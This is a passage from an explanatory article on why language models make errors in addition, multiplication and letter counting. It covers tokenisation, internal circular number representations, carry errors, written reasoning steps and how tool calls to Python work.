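The errors support the same conclusion. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example, accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25 per cent. In nearly all of these wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit, like the 3 in 1183, falls in the next token. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference.

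Newer models show a weaker and less regular version of this effect. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that commas left accuracy unchanged or improved it for some models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. If Gemini tokenises each digit separately, commas can't improve how the digits are grouped and only make the input longer. According to the paper, this can't be the whole reason for the drop.

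Bie and colleagues found clearer signs of the tokeniser's effect in much longer sums. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models made a fair number of errors even at 20 digits. A common error was to shift one of the numbers sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place means calculating 5555550 + 123456, so the answer starts with 567900 instead of 679011. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to read digits in groups of three, mostly shifted by three places, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which read single digits, mostly shifted by one. Both shifts are one full token long, which suggests that the models line numbers up token by token.

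GPT-5 made fewer shifting errors when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits. This doesn't show that groups of three are the problem, because models with single-digit tokens made more shifting errors overall. Perhaps position is harder to track in a longer row of tokens.

Several proposals would improve how the tokeniser groups digits. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) suggests groups of three counted from the right, each marked with its magnitude, because commas separate the groups without showing which is thousands and which is millions. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives every number a single token whose embedding encodes its value, but tests this only on small models.

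Making ordinary tokens longer doesn't solve the problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenisers on the addition of six-digit numbers. With tokens of up to three digits, the model learned embeddings with a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which models seem to use to add. When most six-digit numbers had their own token, the model learned no such pattern, presumably because each token appeared too rarely.

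### Adding on circles

If a model represented numbers only as points on a straight line, 41 and 42 would be almost the same point, and small errors would often turn one into the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models represent numbers using a line and several circles. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 0 to 9 are 36 degrees apart and 10 falls on the same point as 0, so the position gives the last digit. A circle of period 2 separates even from odd numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a helix because moving around a circle and along a line at the same time traces a spiral.

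Their formula describes a number *a* with nine values, one for the line and two for each of four circles:

```
a,  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

A matrix, fitted separately for each layer, turns these nine values into an approximation of the model's hidden state for *a*.

Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles, just as a clock hand that starts at 9 and moves five hours lands on 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore call the method the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small transformers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, uses 6 + 8 as its example. The table also includes the circle of period 100 and the angle between neighbouring numbers.

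| Period | 6 is at | 8 is at | Sum is at | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 (14 − 10) | 36° |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3.6° |

On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4.

The three smaller circles give 0, 4 and 4, which fits 14 and every other number that ends in 4. To choose between them, the model needs a record of the sum's rough size, such as the period-100 circle or the line. The period-100 circle could in principle identify any number below 100 by itself, but its neighbouring positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small disturbance can turn 14 into 13 or 15. Combining it with the smaller circles tolerates much larger disturbances, because if it places the sum anywhere between 10 and 18, the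 only candidate that ends in 4 is 14.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, and later blocks use that to predict the next token.

They tested the formula by activation patching. They replaced the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the new sum, and overwrote that number's hidden state with the one their formula gives for the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state. A formula without circles but with the same number of terms reached only 3.09. So the helix that the formula describes contains most of what GPT-J uses to add. It did less well for other calculations,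 such as multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real hidden state.

Representing numbers with the helix doesn't make a model's addition reliable. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, three models that use it had different accuracy: GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia 6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

### One adding module for sums, months and hours

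Llama 3.1 8B uses this machinery for more than sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Goodfire post, started from questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. It does this even though models represent the months on a circle of their own, where the obvious method would be to move six places round.

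Feucht and colleagues found evidence for this by copying the relevant part of the hidden state from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, after which the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Llama got only 82 per cent of the month questions right, even for offsets of at most a year. Copying also showed that when it had answered wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the hidden state still contained the correct sum (30 in that example) in 63 per cent of the tests, so the addition had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed.

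Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that block. When Feucht and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy on sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they set all the other neurons in the block to zero, it fell only to 86 per cent. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, and the researchers think they may have missed some neurons for the longer periods.

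The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period, and Llama uses circles of period 20 and 50 as well as the four in the table. Two neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model's probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours of the wrong parity, such as from 14 towards 13 and 15, as one would expect if the larger circles were imprecise.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, seems to divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92, while another works out its last digit from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When Anthropic asked Claude how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It probably learned that explanation from text in which people explain sums,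 and the explanation is a poor guide to what the network does.

The component for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one academic citation, it helped predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who describe arithmetic in the same kinds of model as a collection of rules of thumb spread over individual neurons. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a neuron that responds when a sum is even could be part of an algorithm or a rule of thumb. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size before they could reliably steer the model's answers, so other parts of the network probably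 contribute too.

The circles explain how a model does small sums, whose answers fit in one token. For a longer sum, the model has to repeat the process for each part of the answer and carry between them. Three-digit tokens don't remove the need for this. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 process the units, tens and hundreds of a number separately, even when the whole number is a single token.

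### Carries on the borderline

People adding on paper work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it, but a model writes the answer from left to right. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, it has to write the 6 before it writes the digits for the columns that produce the carry.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "carry potential" for the amount a column receives from all the columns to its right. In this sum, the tens column adds up to 14 and contributes 1.4 to the hundreds, and the units column adds up to 11 and contributes 0.11, so the carry potential is 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

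Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Its hidden states varied smoothly with the carry potential, as if the model estimated a value like 1.51 and rounded it down to get the carry. If the estimate is slightly noisy, a potential of 1.51 will still round down to 1, but the estimate for a potential of 0.98 can exceed 1 and produce a carry that isn't there. That would make the digit wrong by exactly one. The errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number, and they were rare elsewhere.

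Bie and colleagues found the same weakness in the larger models by studying their answers. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to exactly 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, they add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts with a 3. Errors on these borderline carries, together with the sideways shifts, accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while most of Gemini's and GPT-5's were shifts.

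A model can be very good at each step of a long sum and still get the answer wrong about half the time. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has around 15 of them. If a model gets each one right independently 99 times in 100, it gets all 15 right 86 per cent of the time. At 95 times in 100, this drops to 46 per cent. Bie and colleagues found that this calculation often described the errors well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better on the last borderline column than it predicts.

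As in the letter-counting experiments, the model sometimes holds the right information when its answer is wrong. Using simple probes, Wen and colleagues could often recover the correct digit from hidden states that led Qwen to write a different one. They went further than the letter-counting studies by checking two signals from the hidden states, the column sum and the carry potential, against each other while the model was writing, which corrected many of the errors.

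### Multiplying 17 by 24

The school method works out 17 × 24 in columns:

1. For the units, 7 × 4 = 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
2. For the tens, 1 × 4 + 7 × 2 = 18, and the carry makes 20. Write 0 and carry 2.
3. For the hundreds, 1 × 2 = 2, and the carry makes 4.

The product of 17 and 24 is 408. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other gives four small products, which then have to be added in columns with their carries. Without the carry from the units column, the tens column would add up to 18 instead of 20, and the answer would be 388. A mistake in the last column can therefore change the first digit, which a model writes first.

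Carries are also much larger in multiplication than in addition. The sum of three numbers never carries more than 2, but in 99 × 99 the tens column carries 17. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the rounding account from addition also describes the errors that small models make in two-digit products. The account fitted worse than a flat line. Products without carries were still easier than products with them, so carries matter, but each column mixes too many small products for the errors to cluster neatly around whole numbers.

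For longer numbers, the middle columns are the hardest. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 pairs of digits. The table shows how many pairs first enter at each column and how many affect its digit in total, including through carries. It also shows which digits a small model learned in an experiment in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025).

| Digit of the answer | New pairs | Pairs that affect it | Learned by ordinary training? |
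|---|---|---|---|
| units | 1 | 1 | yes, early |
| tens | 2 | 3 | yes, early |
| hundreds | 3 | 6 | yes, later |
| thousands | 4 | 10 | no |
| ten thousands | 3 | 13 | no |
| hundred thousands | 2 | 15 | no |
| millions | 1 | 16 | no |
| ten millions | 0 | 16 | yes, early |

The four new pairs in the thousands column involve all eight digits of the two numbers, so changing any one digit can change that column. From there on, nearly every pair matters, either directly or through a carry. The leading digit also depends on all 16 pairs in principle, but a model can usually estimate it from the size of the two numbers. It can't estimate a middle digit this way, because that digit depends on the exact total.

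### Why ordinary training does not find the method

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they gave each digit its own token and had the model read and write numbers units first, so that it never had to write a digit before the columns that carry into it. Even so, it got under 1 per cent of new products right. About 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct, but its accuracy on the thousands to the millions digits never improved. A model with 12 layers did no better.

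They then trained the same two-layer model with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, the training examples include the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and the running total 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers remove some of the steps from the front, until only the question and the answer remain. The model has to keep producing correct answers as the written steps disappear, so it learns to do them internally. Trained this way, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy.

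The two models had the same design and learned from the same products, so Bai and colleagues could compare what they had learned. In the successful model, each attention head in the first layer attends to only two digits at a time, one from each number, and the hidden state at that position then holds information about their product. Different positions hold different products. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the earlier positions that hold the products needed to calculate it. Bai and colleagues compare this to a cache, a store of intermediate results that a program can look up later.

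The hundreds digit of the answer, for example, depends on three new products: hundreds times units, tens times tens, and units times hundreds. The first-layer heads had stored the first product at the units digit of the second number and the other two at its hundreds digit, and the second-layer heads read from both places. The model trained in the ordinary way had no such pattern, and changing an early digit of its input often had little effect on the middle digits of its answer.

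The failure therefore lies in training, since a network of this size can clearly represent a working method. The ordinary model quickly learns the easy digits at both ends. After that, only the middle digits leave any error to correct, and the model gets stuck because no small change to its parameters makes it use all the digit pairs it needs.

If this diagnosis is right, a hint about the missing quantity should be enough. Bai and colleagues added a second training goal, called an auxiliary loss, to next-token prediction. At each digit of the answer, the model also had to predict that column's running total, including the carry from the previous column. For 17 × 24, these totals are 28, 20 and 4. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written-out steps.

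The hint works only for multiplication, as Bai and colleagues point out, and someone who knows which quantity to suggest could write a multiplication program instead. Larger models also do better with ordinary training. The paper cites an experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached about 95 per cent accuracy. But the paper's own experiment shows that tokenisation and the order of writing are not the only obstacles, since the model failed even when both were removed.

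### Errors that are nearly right

Bolton and colleagues measured how often small open models multiply correctly without tools or written steps. They tested 16,991 products, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four digits, and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer. They also counted how many of the wrong tens digits had the correct parity (odd or even). Four of the nine possible wrong digits do, so picking a wrong digit at random would give the correct parity about 44 per cent of the time.

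| Model | Products correct | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer, but the averages obscure this because almost half of the problems used only two-digit numbers. Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent of those right, 18 per cent when a two-digit number was multiplied by a three-digit one, and 2.6 per cent when both numbers had three digits. Qwen3.5 2B still got 26.5 per cent right when both had three digits.

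When Qwen3.5 2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1 per cent on average, or about 60 for 99 × 55 = 5445. It seems to get the size of the answer right and often the parity of a digit, but not the digit itself. This would make sense if the model uses circles like those in addition, because it has only two positions to tell apart on the period-2 circle but ten on the period-10 circle. Bolton and colleagues suggest this explanation but examined only the models' answers. The pattern may also be peculiar to Qwen, since Gemma also splits numbers into single digits and shows no sign of it.

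### How the leading models do without tools

Large models have become much better at exact arithmetic. In May 2025 the website *LLM Mental Math* (2025) published an informal test of 67 models on seven multiplication problems, with five attempts at each. The website repeated the test on newer models in June 2026. The older averages are from *Are LLMs any good at mental math?*, a post about the first round.

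| Digits in the two numbers | 67 models, May 2025 (average) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 66% | 100% |
| 5 × 4 | 58% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 24% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 100% |

The score of zero for nine digits is unreliable because the script checked answers against a rounded product. The exact product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too long for JavaScript's ordinary number format. A model that gave the exact product in 2025 would have been marked wrong. The author fixed this for the new round but did not retest the old models.

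Not every newer model does this well. Out of 35 attempts, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10. The test had only one product for each size, so it is too small to detect rare errors. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* used a larger and more systematic set of problems. It scores each problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits, and finds that accuracy is often close to zero for scores above 100. If this counts the digits of both numbers, two five-digit numbers without zeros score exactly 100 and the nine-digit problem scores 324. The three models that made no errors evidently got well past that limit, at least on that one problem.

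The contrast between arithmetic and research mathematics has also changed, because models have become much better at very hard problems. FrontierMath is a set of such problems, and its top tier, tier 4, is close to research level. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on that tier in early 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 was 13 points ahead of it. Bolton and colleagues list open problems that AI systems have solved, including several Erdős conjectures and the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI published a proof in September 2026.

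In 2025, some models could win medals at mathematics competitions and still fail to add two 20-digit numbers. For GPT-5.5, which appears in both of the 2026 tests, the gap between the two abilities looks smaller. The tests that still find very low accuracy mostly use small models or allow only the answer as output. FrontierMath scores, by contrast, come from models running at their highest reasoning effort, and *LLM Mental Math* let models write out their working. One of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini, worked out 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 by splitting it into easier products and adding them up.

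## How much does it help to write the steps out?

Splitting a hard problem into easier ones, as o3-mini did with its multiplication, also works for counting letters. A model that answers "How many r's are in strawberry?" with just a number must recover the letters of each token, count the r's and add the counts in one forward pass. If it spells the word first and keeps a running count, it spreads the work over many passes, so each pass does much less.

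### One word, letter by letter

Suppose the tokeniser splits "strawberry" into st·raw·berry, and the model writes each letter followed by the number of r's so far:

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

This takes 20 tokens, not counting separators, and so at least 20 forward passes. Most models can do the spelling part. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 correctly spelled 999 out of 1,000 single-token words when asked to put spaces between the letters, so that each letter became its own token. Its one error was "b e c k e n d" for "backend".

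To write each count, the model needs only the letter it has just written and the previous count. At the last r in "strawberry", the previous count is 2, so the new one is 3. The letter and the previous count are both tokens in the input, where attention can reach them, so the model doesn't have to combine a count for "raw" with a count for "berry" inside its hidden states.

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can do in sequence. Writing out intermediate tokens removes that limit. According to Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, a transformer that does this can simulate any computation, given enough steps. This is what a transformer could do in principle, and a trained model may still write the wrong steps.

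### The letters or the running count?

Xu and Ma's models counted no better when they received each letter as its own token, so separate letters are not enough by themselves. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) studied how much writing out the count helps. They sent seven fairly small models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. The standard version had 40 letters, about 22 of one kind and 18 of the other.

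Without written steps, the models did little better than guessing, and the last few letters influenced the answer far more than the rest did. When the models wrote the steps out, every letter had nearly the same influence, as correct counting requires.

Xue and colleagues also tracked attention in four of the models. When a model gave its final answer, its attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones, whether or not it had written any steps. But in the transcripts they examined, the model had gone through the letters in order while writing, and the final answer attended partly to the counts it had written down. They conclude that writing creates a total that the model didn't have before. However, they chose these transcripts as illustrations and did not check whether the hidden states already contained a count, so the written steps might instead help the model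 use a count it already had. They propose a good test, which is to change a written count and see whether the answer changes.

The models needed more tokens for longer sequences, and they had to count from scratch each time. Ten rounds with feedback in one conversation did not teach them to count without writing out the steps. They became more confident but gave the right answer a lower probability. Further training might work better, since Bai and colleagues' small transformer learned to multiply internally after researchers gradually removed its written steps.

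### Letter counts with reasoning switched on and off

Many current models write out steps before they answer, usually in a separate text that users see only in part or as a summary. Developers can often switch this reasoning off or set how much of it the model does. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used letter counting to check that the switch works before studying shopping agents in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They asked six models five questions, 100 times each, with reasoning off and again with reasoning set to high. Three of the questions used invented words, such as "waspbewwy", so the models couldn't answer from memory.

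| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.3 to 99.3 per cent. The last column explains much of the difference between the models. Switching reasoning off removes only the separate reasoning text. The Claude models still spelled words out in their visible answers, while OpenAI's models gave one short sentence. GPT-5.4 miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" all 100 times with reasoning off and counted them correctly all 100 times with it on.

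The link between spelling out and accuracy is weaker than Halimeh and colleagues claim when they call it almost perfect. GPT-5.4 hardly ever spelled a word out, but was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did so in two thirds of its answers. "Waspbewwy" accounts for 100 of GPT-5.4's 116 errors, so without that word the model would have seemed able to count letters directly.

One question asked how many w's are in "raspberry", which has none. All six models answered correctly every time, even with reasoning off, so asking about a missing letter doesn't always mislead a model the way it misled Google's summaries about the word "Google".

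### Prompts that make a model spell first

A user can also ask for the spelling. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, tested this on editing tasks, such as inserting an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence". GPT-4o answered "intellaigenca". Their prompts divide the task into three stages:

1. Spell the word: i n t e l l i g e n c e.
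2. Edit the letters: i n t e a l l i g e a n c e a.
3. Join them up: intealligeancea.

They compared this with ordinary prompts on the 1,000 most frequent English words. The models improved most at inserting letters. GPT-3.5 went from 16 per cent with the best ordinary prompt to 90 per cent, GPT-4o mini from 46 to 81, and Llama 3 8B from 12 to 64. Deleting letters was already easier, and GPT-3.5 improved only from 90 to 95 per cent.

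One of the ordinary prompts asked the model to show its reasoning step by step, without saying which steps. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 got 5 per cent of the insertions right, fewer than when the prompt included a single example. For these older models, which steps they wrote out mattered a great deal.

Xiong and colleagues report that accuracy fell at each stage, from 99 per cent for spelling to 90 per cent for editing and 64 per cent for joining the letters up again. A common error was to write a real word instead, such as "include" where the edited letters spelled "iclude". This fits the detokenisation experiments, in which models rebuild familiar words from unfamiliar pieces.

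Xiong and colleagues also show Llama 3.1 8B reaching a wrong conclusion after correct steps. Asked whether "hello" contains an "a", it answered "Yes", compared each of the five letters with "a", found no match, and then concluded that the fifth letter was "a". The steps came too late to change the answer, as with "seventeen". Halimeh and colleagues found that models could list the letters correctly and then give the wrong total, even when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini miscounted "waspbewwy" in 19 of 100 attempts.

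### Ten practical tasks

People rarely need to count the letters in a word, but many practical tasks depend on exact characters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) includes ten such tasks, among them masking credit card numbers, lining up the columns of a table and reading a game board drawn in letters. The researchers tested nine models, released between 2023 and 2025, on 1,700 items.

The clearest result comes from keystroke decoding, in which the model receives a record of someone's typing, including backspaces, and has to write the resulting text. GPT-4 scored 0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 100. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 0, while DeepSeek-R1, which is based on V3 but reasons in writing first, scored 94. The DeepSeek comparison is fairer, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much besides reasoning. On the keystroke tasks, answers averaged about 20 tokens for GPT-4 and V3, 1,011 for GPT-5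 and 2,102 for R1.

Hou and colleagues also ran o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its low and high settings. The table gives accuracy on five tasks, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke decoding | 0% (21) | 94% (2,102) | 95% (676) | 98% (1,997) |
| Masking private numbers | 54% (241) | 96% (3,216) | 86% (895) | 88% (3,563) |
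| Diagonal lines on a game board | 30% (2,213) | 81% (13,801) | 42% (2,069) | 97% (13,037) |
| Restoring disguised text | 70% (1,366) | 77% (10,151) | 20% (619) | 47% (3,325) |
| Lining up table columns | 41% (425) | 24% (15,281) | 34% (2,436) | 59% (23,276) |

The effect of a smaller budget depends on the task. On the game board, o4-mini's score fell from 97 to 42 per cent, but on the first two tasks it lost only 2 or 3 points while using a quarter to a third of the tokens. Reasoning does not always help. On the table task, R1 wrote about 36 times as many tokens as V3 and lined up fewer tables correctly.

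### When more steps make things worse

Hou and colleagues tested the effect of length directly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's outputs. The task was to convert short DNA, RNA and protein sequences from one form to another. When the model tried to stop early, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut it off at a chosen token budget. Its answers became more similar to the correct ones as the budget rose to about 2,048 tokens, then less similar beyond that.

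This is limited evidence for a general rule. In the main test, the same model got none of the sequence items exactly right, so the curve shows how close its wrong answers were. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished may also do more harm than letting the model determine when to reason for longer. o4-mini did better on the high setting than on the low one for every task in the table.

Small distilled models generally did badly. On maps from the puzzle game Sokoban, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 11 per cent, compared with 29 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, although it wrote 2,839 tokens per answer instead of 41. The 32-billion version benefited on that task, with 69 per cent against 37. Long reasoning seems to add errors when a small model can't keep track of the characters.

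Newer open models show a similar mixture. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on counting the letters in English words. Without reasoning first, models got 97.7 per cent right when the word was a single token and 46.2 per cent when it was six or more. With reasoning, they got 100 and 75 per cent right. So reasoning made up for part of the drop in accuracy, though words with more tokens are also longer, and the results with and without reasoning come from partly different models.

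When the prompt contained four examples, Qwen3.6 27B scored 88.6 per cent with reasoning and 95.2 per cent without it at judging whether a string reads the same backwards. With no examples, reasoning helped slightly.

### Long strings and identical items

Spelling works well for single words partly because words are short. Small error rates compound over longer outputs, as they do with the carries in a long sum. If errors are independent, a model that copies 99.9 per cent of characters correctly gets a ten-letter word right 99 per cent of the time but a string of 1,000 characters only 37 per cent of the time. Training does not require a perfect copy either. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimises the average error per token, which one wrong token in a long output barely changes.

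Leading models make mistakes when copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and lists of measurements. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50 per cent. Accuracy was also lower on more repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues think that models find their place by looking for text similar to what they have just written, which fails when several stretches look the same. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

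Repetition also makes written counting less reliable. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a's separated by commas, and measured the length beyond which each model was usually wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. For the 77 models they could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in this limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. Their explanation is that a note such as "40 so far" is useful only if the model can find the 40th item again, and identical items give it nothing to search for.

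Distinct items are easier to list. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested two small models with hidden reasoning switched off. They had to list every city with a score in passages of about 10,000 tokens and then give the total. Qwen3 8B got both the list and the total right for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma 4 E4B did so for 229. The passages contained at most ten cities each, so the short lists may have helped as much as the distinct names.

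The hardest task in *SyntaxBench* is to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model scored 6.75 per cent, even with reasoning. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so writing out each character with a running count would take over 4,000 tokens per document, and the model could make a mistake at any step.

### Paying for the steps

Even short words take more reasoning tokens than the minimum. For words of nine or ten letters, the four OpenAI and Google models in Halimeh and colleagues' test used a median of 65 to 284. Companies charge for these tokens as output, and generating them makes the user wait. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes how developers now offer reasoning in levels. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", while several open models use their highest level by default. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort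 setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

A product setting can therefore cause a wrong letter count. GPT-5 sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons more deeply, depending partly on how complex the request is. "How many w's are in waspbewwy?" looks simple, so it may well go to the fast model, although written steps made the most difference for this kind of question.

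## How does a model use a calculator or run code?

A model can write one short line of Python to count the w's in "waspbewwy", and Python gets the count right every time. The model only produces tokens. Other software reads them, runs the code and adds the result to the model's input. This exchange is called a tool call, and a model can also use it to multiply numbers exactly.

### One call from start to finish

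Suppose a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry", and the developer of the chatbot has set up a tool called run_python.

1. The software sends the model the question together with a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, a block of instructions in the input, in a syntax that the model has met in training. They are ordinary tokens, and developers pay for them.
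2. The model writes a call instead of an answer. In simplified form, the call is `{"tool": "run_python", "code": "print('strawberry'.count('r'))"}`.
3. The tokeniser's decoder joins the tokens into characters. The software recognises the text as a call and extracts the line of code.
4. Python runs the line and prints 3.
5. The software adds the 3 to the conversation, and the tokeniser converts it into a token.
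6. The model continues from this longer input and writes that "strawberry" has three r's.

"The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model computes nothing while Python runs. It also has no memory of the earlier request, so the software resends the question, the tool descriptions and the call along with the result. For a longer task, the developer's program repeats these steps until the model writes an ordinary answer. Each call and its result share an ID, so the results can be matched to the right calls when the model makes several at once.

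Commercial systems mostly use JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data, but any format works if the software can recognise it. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), the model writes (12 + 6) / 3 between two calculator tags, then the software writes 6 between two result tags. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) pairs a main model with a second one that handles the tools. When the second model writes calc(564*848), software calculates the product and forces the tokens for "=478272" into that model's text.

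### Why Python can count letters that the model cannot

In the call, "strawberry" is still a row of tokens, perhaps st·raw·berry. The decoder turns them back into the ten characters s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r and y before Python runs the code, and the count command compares each character with r. The decoder does the same for every reply that a user reads.

The model therefore only needs to copy the word and write a suitable command, which it can do without knowing how many r's "berry" contains. This is why the programming models in Xu and Ma's tests could solve letter tasks in Python but still fail when asked directly.

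The word may split into different tokens after a quotation mark, where it has no space in front, but models have seen common words in both forms many times.

### An eight-digit multiplication

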